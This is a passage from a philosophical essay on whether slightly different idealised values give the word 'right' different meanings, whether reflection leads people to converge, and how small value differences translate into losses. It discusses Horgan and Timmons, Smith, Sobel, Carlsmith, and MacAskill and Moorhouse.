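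It is also unclear which property Agents 1 and 2 share. If it fits Agent 1's values, then Agent 2 is wrong whenever the price is between 1,000 and 1,001. If it fits a value halfway between theirs, each is wrong in half of that range. Speaker relativism allows neither result, because both agents know exactly what their own values imply.

Perhaps "near enough" is only a practical rule. Two people standing a few steps apart can discuss whether it is hot "here", even though they mean slightly different places. It seems sensible to treat Agents 1 and 2 the same way when the price is 900. But at 1,000.50, the small difference between their values is the only thing they have to discuss, so they can't ignore it.

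### Coarse meaning

A third rule bases the shared word "right" on both agents' standards. The claim that an offer is right is true if both standards favour accepting it, false if both oppose it, and indeterminate if they conflict.

| Price of 1,000 units of A | Agent 1's standard | Agent 2's standard | "Accepting is right", on the coarse meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 units of B | Accept | Accept | True |
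| 1,000.50 units of B | Refuse | Accept | Indeterminate |
| 1,200 units of B | Refuse | Refuse | False |

Some philosophers treat vague words this way. There may be no exact height at which people become tall, but someone is definitely tall if they count as tall wherever we might reasonably draw the line. Oddly, this approach makes "accepting is either right or not right" true even at 1,000.50, because it is true by both standards, although neither "accepting is right" nor "accepting is not right" is true by both.

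Coarse meaning lets the agents agree at a price of 900. It also allows for ordinary mistakes, since if the minister adds up the costs wrongly and says it's right to accept a price of 1,200, that is false, and both agents can say so. But at 1,000.50 neither agent can truly say that accepting is right or that it isn't. Idealised agents know what their words mean, so they would presumably stop making either claim and say only which choice they preferred. The rule therefore gives them a common subject at every price except those where their answers differ.

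The indeterminate band also depends on whose standards we include. Adding Agent 1,001 would extend it from 1,000 to 2,000. Horgan and Timmons raise a similar problem for theories on which widely accepted platitudes alone fix the meaning of moral words. Some of these platitudes are formal, such as the principle that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. Others are more substantive, such as the claim that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing. Horgan and Timmons argue that even together these platitudes don't pick out a single property, so very many moral claims would be neither true nor false.

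That objection is serious if "right" is supposed to have one coarse meaning for everybody, but much weaker for two people whose values are almost the same. Agents 1 and 2 leave open a range of prices only a thousandth as wide as the price itself, although how much they could lose within that range is a separate question.

### Newton, Einstein and gravity

A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell objected to identifying a word's meaning with detailed criteria for applying it. Newton's and Einstein's theories give different detailed accounts of gravity. If those accounts defined "gravity", the two physicists would have been talking about different things, and we couldn't say that one theory had replaced the other. The commenter thought it better to treat both as theories of gravity in a vaguer, coarser sense, so that we can explain how they conflict and why one is more successful.

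On this view, Agents 1 and 2 could have different detailed theories of the same thing, rightness. The agents give the same verdict at almost every price, just as the two theories of gravity make almost the same predictions about a falling apple. It is enough to define gravity vaguely, as whatever makes apples fall and keeps the planets in their orbits, and leave physicists to find out the rest.

Physicists can do this because they have something to study. Mercury's orbit shifts over time in the same way whichever theory people accept, and Newton's theory describes that shift slightly wrongly while Einstein's describes it better. For the analogy to hold, something would have to exist that could show one of the agents to be wrong about a price of 1,000.50. The agents already know everything about what health and schooling do for people, so further observation won't help. A realist can say that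 rightness exists anyway and that one of the agents has misjudged it, but then the agents' own values don't determine what they are talking about.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, discusses Gilbert Harman's argument for moral relativism, which begins with Einstein's discovery that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. Harman thought it would be uncharitable to conclude that everyone before Einstein was wrong whenever they said two things happened at once. He preferred to interpret their judgments as true relative to a frame, and he treated moral judgments the same way, with moral frameworks in place of frames of reference.

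This model fits Agents 1 and 2 fairly well. Two people walking past each other differ very slightly over which distant events are happening now, and neither is mistaken. But Dogramaci points out that "there is no Einstein for morality". Physicists had strong independent evidence that simultaneity is relative. Harman's evidence is that people have different moral outlooks and can't always resolve their differences by reasoning, and this doesn't settle which of the two models to accept.

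Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, argues that realists need people in a serious moral dispute to be referring to the same property, and that we have excellent reason to doubt they are when the disagreement is fundamental. The commenter's analogy shows that two people can refer to the same thing with a word even if their detailed criteria for it differ, so identical criteria can't be a general requirement for meaning the same thing. But the analogy doesn't remove Horn's doubt about fundamental moral disagreements.

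### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd, a realist, thinks there is "a single objective property which we're all talking about" when we call things good (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his theory, a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use. Roughly, a property regulates a word's use if what people say using the word tends, over time, to become true of that property. People could talk about water long before they knew its chemical composition because the substance guided their use of the word. Likewise, two people with very different moral views can both be talking about rightness if the same property regulates how they both use "right".

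In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons devised a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to test this theory. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants mean XYZ when they say "water", so an Earth chemist has no reason to object if one of them says that water is not H2O.

On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "good" much as we do. They use these words in deciding what to do, usually act on their conclusions, and treat those conclusions as especially important. But in the thought experiment, a consequentialist property, one that depends only on an action's results, regulates our use of moral words, while a property described by a duty-based theory regulates theirs. If "right" worked like "water", visitors from the two planets could not have a moral disagreement. Horgan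 and Timmons think it's obvious that they could. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers regard the objection as fatal to any naturalist form of realism it applies to.

The 1996 version comes closer to the case of idealised agents. Horgan and Timmons suppose that all humans would accept a single consequentialist theory if they adjusted their principles, judgments and other beliefs until everything fitted together ideally well. Martians who did the same would accept a single duty-based theory. If the theory each species would reach fixes what its moral words refer to, then humans and Martians mean different things by "right". But Horgan and Timmons think that if the two species lived and traded with each other, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

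Horgan and Timmons don't expect human beings to converge in this way. They cite Putnam's disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both had thought carefully about the question and knew the available relevant facts. Horgan and Timmons think it would be desperate to insist that further reflection would bring them together.

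The Moral Twin Earth objection is aimed at realism, but it also applies to speaker relativism, on which each person's idealised values fix what their word "right" refers to, as the ideal theory does for a whole species. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, replies, much as Finlay would, that people can disagree even if their terms have different referents. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, reports that others accept that the two communities only seem to disagree. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that the example is underdescribed, and that the two communities don't disagree once the details are filled in. On one way of filling them in, he argues, they agree.

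### Making the two communities more alike

*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes a twin society very similar to ours, where the features that fix the reference of moral words are only slightly different, so the two communities needn't hold famous rival theories. We can also suppose that everyone on Earth would end up with Agent 1's values and everyone on the other planet with Agent 2's.

*Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) defends a theory on which a moral word refers to whatever property comes closest to playing the role that a community's everyday moral theory gives it. In the paper's example, Sonya, from Earthrealm, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from Outworld, says that it isn't. This exchange is a counterexample to the theory only if their communities are similar enough that the two seem to disagree, but different enough that their moral words refer to different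 properties.

If the communities are too different, they no longer seem to disagree. Suppose people on Outworld call an action "right" only if it involves hard physical exercise, and say that doing "obligatory" things helps people to lose fat and live longer. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness. If the communities are too similar, the same property may come closest to playing both roles, in which case the theory implies that Sonya and Kano are talking about the same thing. Elliott and Isserow aren't sure that any example avoids both problems, but they assume for the sake of argument that one does.

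So the impression of disagreement seems to weaken only when the difference in values is large. If a visitor from Agent 2's planet says that the minister should accept a price of 1,000.50, and someone from Earth denies it, it would be strange to say that the visitor isn't talking about morality. This is roughly what we would expect from Sarkissian and colleagues' results, since their participants were most inclined to say that someone must be wrong when the two judges were alike.

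The impression may be less reliable when the difference is small, though. When two people report 1.000 and 1.001, we suspect that one of them has made a small error of measurement or arithmetic. We have stipulated that neither agent has, but that's hard to keep in mind. With a large difference, we can more easily believe that both people have thought the matter through and care about different things.

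On Elliott and Isserow's theory, it is also harder for Agents 1 and 2 to share a referent than it might be for two real communities. Everyday moral theories are rough and probably contain mistakes, so perhaps no property perfectly plays the role either community's theory describes, and the same property comes closest for both. But Agents 1 and 2 have idealised values, which aren't rough in this way. The property of being an offer to accept if A is worth 1.000 fits Agent 1's values perfectly, and a different property fits Agent 2's perfectly. Unless some properties are easier to refer to than others, neither agent has any reason to accept an approximate fit.

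Elliott and Isserow argue that Sonya and Kano could disagree even without a common referent. Suppose that on Outworld "conscious" means what we mean by "able to speak". Kano says it's fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya says it isn't. They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because some conscious beings can speak and Kano thinks it's fine to torture those. In the same way, whatever each of them means by "obligatory", Sonya believes, and Kano doesn't, that there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity.

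By that reasoning, Agents 1 and 2 disagree at a price of 1,000.50 if one believes there is most reason to accept and the other believes there is most reason to refuse. But this follows only if both mean the same thing by "reason", and a speaker relativist about "right" may well be a relativist about "reason" too. Elliott and Isserow consider a case in which every normative word differs between the communities. They reply that the communities' theories would still conflict about the non-normative world, for instance about what motivates people. The two agents can't differ in that way, because reflection would already have removed any false belief about human psychology from either agent's outlook.

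### Communities and rival concepts

Dogramaci questions whether rival moral communities disagree, in the sense of having beliefs that can't all be true. He finds it intuitive that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but he has no firm intuition about whether the Aztecs disagreed with the ancient Egyptians over whether it was permissible to remove the heart from a human sacrifice. He would be glad if they didn't. If many groups disagree and none has better evidence than the rest, each group is probably wrong, but if the groups have different concepts, they can all be right.

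He proposes that each community has its own concept of permissibility, which applies to whatever its members typically call permissible. Since people defer to their community about what words mean, a racist congressman can't make his opinions true just by having unusual values. On this account, two people share a subject because they belong to the same community, not because their values are close. Agents 1 and 2 therefore contradict each other at 1,000.50 if they belong to the same community but not if they belong to different ones, even though their values are equally close in both cases.

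This avoids the problem of the thousand steps, provided that each person belongs to only one relevant community. Dogramaci admits that the boundaries are hard to specify. The proposal may also leave it unsettled which agent is right. If half of a community has Agent 1's values and half has Agent 2's, there is no typical verdict when the price is between 1,000 and 1,001, so the concept seems indeterminate there.

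Dogramaci also discusses Robert Williams's defence of the theory that people have whichever concepts make the best sense of them as rational. Williams supposes, for illustration, that Kant's moral theory is correct. He then imagines Sally, who became a utilitarian after careful thought and blames people when she judges that they have acted wrongly. Williams says that she has the same concept of wrongness as a Kantian but applies it mistakenly. He also imagines Suzy, who relies on no theory. As soon as she sees that an action fails to maximise happiness, she judges it wrong and blames the person who did it. If we attribute our concept to her, her blame makes sense but her judgment looks irrational, so Williams holds that it is indeterminate whether she shares our concept.

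Williams thinks people like Suzy are rare. Dogramaci thinks most of us resemble her, since a person who looks at a pork chop and thinks it's fine to eat doesn't first consult a theory. Agents 1 and 2 have reflected at least as carefully as Sally. But if the value each places on A is basic rather than derived from a theory, they may be closer to Suzy. It could then be indeterminate whether they share a concept, not just whether that concept applies at a few prices.

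If people can have rival moral concepts, then, as Matti Eklund asks in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), are our own the right ones to use? Dogramaci gives what Eklund calls the complacent reply, that the meaning of "right" in the question settles the answer. Agent 1 can truly say that the right concept is the one that gives A a value of 1.000, and Agent 2 can truly say that it is the one that gives A a value of 1.001. Dogramaci thinks there is nothing further to ask. Eklund accepts that it is very hard to state what else he is asking, since any normative word he uses will express one of the rival concepts.

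If there is a real question about which concept should guide us, it remains even when the concepts are almost the same. The minister still has to accept or refuse a price of 1,000.50, and the answer depends on which concept the minister uses. The question feels more urgent when the alternatives are strange. Dogramaci imagines someone who is horrified that we could have ended up with a concept that applied to screaming at purple things, but hardly anyone would be horrified to learn that they had nearly ended up with 1.001 instead of 1.000.

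## Would idealisation give different people the same values?

We stipulated that Ines and Tomas still rank the two towns differently after ideal reflection. Some philosophers doubt that this could be true of anyone, because they think ideal reflection would lead different people to the same values. This claim is called convergence. If it were true of all human beings, everyone's "right" would refer to the same property, and speaker relativism would do little to undermine ordinary moral argument.

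Speaker relativism doesn't need convergence, since a speaker relativist can say that Ines and Tomas both speak truly. But on some theories, there are moral truths only where idealised people agree. Defenders of those theories have to explain what happens if idealised people agree about almost everything.

### Ideal observers who nearly agree

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example by approving of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine every outcome, has no special attachment to anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

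On this theory, ordinary people like Bob and Sally would both be talking about the reactions of the same observers, however different their own values were. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as an explanation of how people genuinely disagree.

But suppose that Ines and Tomas are both ideal observers. They could be, because neither set of values mentions its owner. Then not every ideal observer would approve of choosing the equal town, and not every one would approve of choosing the richer town, so neither choice is right. Tomas can truly say that choosing the equal town isn't right, but that doesn't make his own favourite right. Their shared verdict on cruelty still holds, since both condemn it.

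In the 1980s Thomas Carson argued that ideal observers could disagree, while Charles Taliaferro defended Firth's assumption that they would all react alike. If Carson is right, a defender of ideal observer theory can accept that some choices are neither right nor wrong, or can say that each person's "right" refers to the reactions of a particular observer, such as an idealised version of that person. The second option is very close to speaker relativism.

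The damage is small if the only observers are people like Ines and Tomas. But "any ideal observer" covers everyone who could meet the description, and a single possible observer who approved of cruelty would make it false that cruelty is wrong. Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal probably excludes such a person, but it also makes right and wrong depend, oddly, on what is normal for human beings.

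Lewis's theory is more flexible because he allowed that value might be relative to a group, so the "we" whose idealised dispositions settle what is valuable need not be everyone. If "we" means all of humanity, one dissenter is enough to stop something being a value. If "we" means people who would value the same things as the speaker, Ines and Tomas are in the same group when the subject is cruelty but in different groups when it is the towns. A tiny divergence is then only a small problem for Lewis's theory. But if the members of a group have to agree about everything, and people always differ slightly, each group will have only one member.

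### Smith's convergence requirement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made convergence a condition of anyone having any normative reasons, which justify an action, as opposed to the desires and beliefs that cause it. He held that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out what full rationality involves. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, is not depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together coherently. None of these conditions specifies what the agent must want.

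Smith argued that there are reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. Otherwise, "there is a reason to do this" would mean one thing when Ines said it and another when Tomas did, which is the same problem speaker relativism has with "right". He also thought that a reason that depended on the desires a person happened to start with would be arbitrary, and so couldn't justify anything.

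Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, requires every possible agent whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism to converge. Agreement among actual people isn't enough. He imagines that every actual person wants only one thing for its own sake, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who all wanted something else.

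On Smith's view, rational people can converge without all liking the same drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. People with different tastes can therefore agree about what to do given each set of tastes. Sobel points out that this works only for preferences we are willing to set aside when we imagine not having them. He borrows an example from Gibbard, who would happily eat spinach if he liked it, but opposes cruelty even in the case where he wants to be cruel. Gibbard calls preferences of the second kind ideals. To converge fully, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are ideals and share the same ideals. Some people treat dressing fashionably as an ideal, so the agents would have to agree about much more than morality.

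Convergence in Smith's sense also does not remove all conflicts. Sobel notes that if every rational agent wanted only their own pleasure, they would all have converged, because each would want the same thing "for myself". Vera and Otto could therefore satisfy Smith's requirement while fighting over their aunt's house. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines an apparent tension between the demand for convergence and Smith's acceptance that a parent has special reasons to care for her own child.

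Ines and Tomas don't converge even in this sense, because each treats the weight of equality as an ideal. The implications of Smith's theory for them depend on how we read its convergence requirement. On the strict reading, which Sobel takes from the 1994 book, rational agents must converge completely or nobody has any reasons. A disagreement about one thousandth of a unit of schooling would then mean that nobody has a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He suggests that Smith should say only that a person has a reason to do something if all rational agents would want it done in those circumstances.

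Smith's 2024 restatement has wording that fits each reading. He still says that people have normative reasons if and only if fully rational agents would converge, but he also describes desirability one feature at a time, as being the object of a desire on which everyone would converge. If we take it feature by feature, a small divergence removes very little. Ines and Tomas both want equality for its own sake, and both want people to fare well, so there is a reason to choose each town, but no fact about which reason is stronger. Similarly, Agents 1 and 2 both have most reason to give up 900 units of B for 1,000 units of A, but there is no answer to whether they have most reason to give up 1,000.50.

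Sobel rejects even the weaker form of the requirement. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and he thinks that this alone gives him a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents might want. He also doesn't think that people would be talking past each other without convergence. Ines and Tomas can discuss whether Tomas has a reason to choose the richer town, because on Sobel's view the answer depends on what Tomas would want after proper deliberation, no matter who is asking. But this gives them a shared subject only when they discuss one person's reasons. Sobel accepts that his approach probably can't provide reasons that apply to every rational agent as such, and moral reasons are the ones people most often suppose to be like that.

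### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may argue over legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences, and they would stop arguing if they knew what would happen. People also have similar brains, needs and emotions, so it would be surprising if careful thought led them to completely different values.

In 1994, Smith argued partly from history. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have settled disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's. He thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. He shared Derek Parfit's view that religious belief had held moral reasoning back, and that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to say whether it would end in agreement.

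Sobel doubts that history supports this. The arguments that produced agreement often contained mistakes, and the people who heard them were often in no position to object. Many already shared a moral vocabulary and education with the speaker, who may have been persuasive for reasons other than the quality of the argument. To support Smith, we would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. If religion distorted moral reasoning, the many agreements that relied on religious authority aren't evidence of where undistorted reasoning leads.

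Smith now thinks his case for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to bring all his beliefs and desires into balance and seriously considers the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another. Each has found grounds that satisfy him for rejecting the other's premises.

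To show that one of them has made a mistake, Smith would need to say which premises deserve to be believed. He can't say "the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable", because on his theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would desire, and he is still trying to establish who those reasoners are. In 1994 he blamed groupthink and intellectual arrogance for failures to converge. He now accepts that he couldn't define either without assuming which conclusions were correct.

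Smith has since tried to start from the nature of agency instead. Some kinds of thing have their own standard. A parasite is good of its kind if it succeeds in living off its host, and we can say this without approving of parasites. Smith thinks agents also have an internal standard, which concerns how well they can know the world and satisfy their desires in it. He thinks all possible reflective agents therefore have the same moral obligations. Even if he is right, it isn't obvious that these obligations would be specific enough to help Ines and Tomas. Two agents could share every obligation that comes with being an agent and still differ over how much welfare to give up for a more equal town.

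### Archimedes and the Romans

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for expecting agreement concerns what the first very powerful AI should do. In 2008 he wanted it to act on the values that human beings would have after reflection. A commenter called Roko replied that he would leave out people whose values he thought dangerous, and would probably include only between a thousand and a million people whose outlook was fairly similar to his own.

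Yudkowsky thought this showed too much confidence. He said a good plan should be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse had carried it out. The Romans were attacking Archimedes' city, and no doubt he thought the two sides had very important philosophical differences. He might have believed that the fate of humanity depended on whether the reflective values of Syracuse or those of Rome prevailed. Yudkowsky asked whether Roko could remember any of those differences without looking them up.

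A society's values can be forgotten for many reasons. Rome captured Syracuse, for example, which makes it harder to learn what its citizens believed two thousand years ago. The defeat didn't show that their values were mistaken or that they would have given them up after reflection.

The two cities also look alike to us because they shared so much that we now reject, such as slavery. The more important comparison is between both of them and us. Yudkowsky's test assumes that a plan based on reflective values could have turned out well in Archimedes's hands, which presumably means that an idealised Archimedes would have condemned slavery. Perhaps he would have, but someone who doubts convergence would deny this, and the story gives no independent reason to believe it.

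Two years after the exchange, a reader asked what Yudkowsky meant when he said that we may not be much "wiser" than the people of Syracuse. If moral truth depends on the values in our own heads, it isn't clear what we would be wiser about. Yudkowsky could answer that we are wiser if our beliefs are closer to those we would hold after reflection. But then comparing our wisdom with that of Archimedes makes sense only if reflection would lead him and us to the same beliefs.

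The argument does work against Roko. People caught up in a conflict are bad judges of how deep their differences go, and Roko was proposing to rely on that kind of judgment. But they may be just as bad at judging how deep their similarities go. The example is also weak evidence about people who are nearly alike, because nobody would remember a slight difference in how two cities weighed equality against wealth.

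Yudkowsky claims that human beings would converge, but not that all possible minds would. A critic in a later discussion complained that Yudkowsky had explained how convergence would give us something like moral realism but hadn't argued that humans would converge. Another commenter mentioned psychopaths and put them at about 1% of the population. Yudkowsky had already admitted that some psychopaths, even when fully informed, might refuse an imagined pill that would make them care about others.

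### Coherent people with strange values

Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. In a paper defending the man, Sharon Street argues that people like him could be perfectly coherent, and that if they are, no further standard makes their values mistaken.

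*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell's reply to Street, reports Street's point that the man might change at midnight and bitterly regret the painful operation he has booked for Tuesday. His earlier selves would then be plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, and this conflict between desires at different times might explain why he seems irrational. A man who remains unconcerned all through Tuesday and is glad of the bargain on Wednesday is a clearer test, because he has no such conflict. Chappell thinks Street overlooks a further way of understanding the case.

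If even one such person is possible, Smith's requirement has a problem. The man would not converge with everyone else about Tuesday pain, so nobody would have a reason to avoid pain on a Tuesday. Other coherent eccentrics could likewise remove everyone's reasons to avoid pain on other days, or to be kind. These people don't have to exist for the problem to arise. Chappell argues in *Ideal Disagreement* (2010) that a merely possible disagreement between ideal agents matters just as much as an actual one. Thermometers are different, because an actual thermometer that gives another reading is evidence that yours may be faulty, but an imagined one is not.

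As a realist, Chappell can say that the man indifferent to Tuesdays is unreasonable, however coherent he is. Smith and Firth can't say this unless something in their description of the ideal agent already excludes him. Speaker relativists can accept Street's conclusion, though they may not like it, because on their view the man's "right" has a different referent from ours.

None of this shows that Ines and Tomas are possible, because they started out alike and neither has strange values. Street's examples show that information and coherence don't give every conceivable agent the same values, but the examples leave open whether two similar human beings would end up with the same values.

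### One person, several ideal selves

So far we have assumed that each person has one set of idealised values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has doubts about this, although he is sympathetic to theories that appeal to idealised values. Human beings have a tangle of habits, feelings and principles rather than a list of basic goals. Idealisation has to make these consistent, and Carlsmith asks which way of doing so counts as the ideal one.

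Giving a person full information doesn't seem to favour any values, but someone who knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being tells him that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether to trust this judgment or whether the being has become an alien.

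The order in which people get information can also affect how it changes them. Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it. She might call it brainwashing beforehand, but after reading it she would say that it had helped her see the truth.

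If her present attitudes decided which process to use, she couldn't be wrong about how to reflect, although she could be wrong about everything else. She may also be undecided about which process to use. Asking what her idealised self would choose is circular until we know which idealised self we mean. That self's recommendation also wouldn't show that the process was a good one, because someone who had been brainwashed might sincerely recommend brainwashing.

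The question about Ines and Tomas can also arise for a single person. Suppose someone begins with no settled view about the value of A and B, and one reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to Agent 1's values and another to Agent 2's. If those values give "right" different referents, it is unclear what she now refers to when she uses the word. The difference between two people's idealised values may well be smaller than the differences among the values that either of them could reach.

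Carlsmith considers several replies. Every sensible process of idealisation might lead to the same values. If not, the results might still have so much in common that the differences don't matter. For example, he doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so he can safely conclude that doing so would be a mistake. A speaker relativist could also apply the coarse meaning from the case of Agents 1 and 2 to a single person, so that her moral claims are indeterminate wherever her possible idealised values conflict.

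Carlsmith concludes that reflection alone can't settle what to care about. At some point people have to decide, and in deciding they partly create their values rather than discover them. If so, two people could have the same information, reason equally well and decide differently without either making a mistake.

### Walks that drift apart

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. This requires more than agreement, because people could agree on a mistaken view, or understand what is good without being motivated to pursue it. But most of their arguments are about whether people would agree at all.

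They don't find present agreement very reassuring. Nearly everyone values health, but health is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can both support a new hospital. If they had much more power over how people live, they would start to want different things. The life with the most pleasure might be an unchanging state of bliss, in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

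People also have reasons to go along with the views around them. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now really do agree with the rest of American society in disapproving of polygamy, but moral reflection doesn't seem to have produced this agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, whichever way they went. If their directions differ by just one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart at that point, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

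Past moral progress doesn't persuade them either. Much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values, but this may have been a single trend that could have gone differently. If China had industrialised first, for example, modern values might be less individualistic. Or perhaps liberal values help industrial economies to grow, and will lose their advantage when economies change. We also naturally approve of these changes, since the same history shaped our standards. By other standards the record looks worse. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, could object to the fall in family sizes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the US would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

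MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument depends on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are, people might discover them and agree, although they might not want to act on them. If there aren't, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect agreement in every detail. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want to maximise pleasure, still have to decide which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. People with broader values must also decide how to trade one good against another and how quickly each good loses value as there is more of it. Reflection itself involves similar choices, such as how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions. Better information, even from superintelligent advisers, wouldn't settle these questions.

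The comparison with walking makes drifting apart look inevitable because nothing on an open plain draws the walkers together. Reflection may be more like rain falling on hills. Drops that land miles apart in one valley run into the same river, while two that land side by side on a ridge can end up in different seas. If this is the better picture, reflection would remove most small differences between people and greatly increase a few. Neither result would give us a pair like Ines and Tomas, who end up with almost the same values. For that, reflection would have to bring people's values close together without making them identical. This could happen with the questions that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Shared psychology might lead two people to care about both equality and welfare without fixing the exact rate at which they would trade one for the other.

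Carlsmith distinguishes two claims. The first is that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. The second, value fragility, is that a future optimised intensely for one value system would have little value according to a slightly different one. Either could be true without the other. Reflection might lead nearly everyone to the same values, even if any remaining difference would be disastrous. Or people might all end up with slightly different values but be content with futures optimised for each other's.

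Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about reflection is false, and that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He doesn't argue for this at length, and it fits awkwardly with his worry about the novel, since two near-copies of the altruist could reach very different conclusions if only one of them read it. But he only says "often", so Ines and Tomas could still be an exception, which is all their case requires.

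## When does a small difference in values cause a large loss?

Suppose two people, like Ines and Tomas, still have slightly different values after reflection, and only one of them gets to shape the future. Carlsmith describes an informal argument for value fragility, the claim that the other person would then lose almost everything. Two similar sets of values may be correlated across the options people usually consider, but someone with great power can search a much larger range, and the correlation may break down there. The best option by one set of values might then be no better than a random one by the other. Carlsmith admits that we would need to say a lot more about when and why this happens. It depends on how the two sets of values are similar. The size of the loss also depends on whether we measure it as an amount or as a fraction.

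### Opposite choices and small losses

Lena and Karim are idealised agents deciding how to use N units of resources. Each unit can support one happy life, either calm or adventurous. Lena values a calm life at 0.501 and an adventurous one at 0.499, and Karim values them the other way round. Both think the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

If Lena decides, every life will be calm, and if Karim decides, every life will be adventurous. These two worlds are very different, but Karim values the calm one at 0.499N and the adventurous one at 0.501N, so he loses only 0.002N if Lena decides.

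If N is 10^30, the loss is 2 × 10^27. By Karim's standards, this is as bad as losing about 4 × 10^27 adventurous lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. It is also only about 0.4% of the value of his favourite world.

The absolute loss determines how large a fixed sacrifice Karim should be willing to make to get his way. If changing Lena's mind meant that a million fewer lives would exist, he should still do it, because he would gain far more than that. The proportional loss determines how much risk he should accept. Suppose he could take the decision away from Lena, but the attempt might cause human extinction, which we assign a value of zero. If the probability of extinction is p, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × 0.501N to him, while leaving the decision to Lena is worth 0.499N. These are equal when p is 0.002/0.501, or about 0.4%, so he should refuse any greater risk.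 N cancels out, so the answer is the same whether the world contains a thousand lives or 10^30.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles like this in *No Easy Eutopia* to define how valuable a future is. They give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. If we treat Karim's favourite world as the best feasible one, Lena's world is worth about 0.996 to him.

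A percentage like this depends on what counts as zero. Suppose extinction isn't possible, and that if Lena and Karim can't agree, half the lives will be calm and half adventurous. Both value that world at 0.5N. By Karim's values, his favourite world is 0.001N better than this even split and Lena's is 0.001N worse, even though hers is still nearly perfect compared with extinction.

### Why a larger world doesn't change the fraction

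If N were a billion times larger, Karim's absolute loss would be a billion times larger too, but so would the value of his favourite world. He would still lose about 0.4%.

This is because Karim values resources linearly, so for him twice as much of the same thing is twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that on views like this, each large enough parcel of resources contributes independently to the total value. The best possible world therefore repeats the most valuable arrangement as often as resources allow. If Karim thinks Lena's favourite arrangement is 99.6% as good as his, then for him a billion copies of hers are 99.6% as good as a billion copies of his. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. If all of them were at stake, Karim's loss would be equivalent to losing about 80 million galaxies, which is still only 0.4% of the total.

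The fraction of value lost can depend on scale if value isn't linear. Suppose Karim thinks the value of a world approaches an upper limit as it contains more good lives. In a large enough world, Lena's choice and his own would both come very close to that limit, and the fraction he loses would shrink towards zero.

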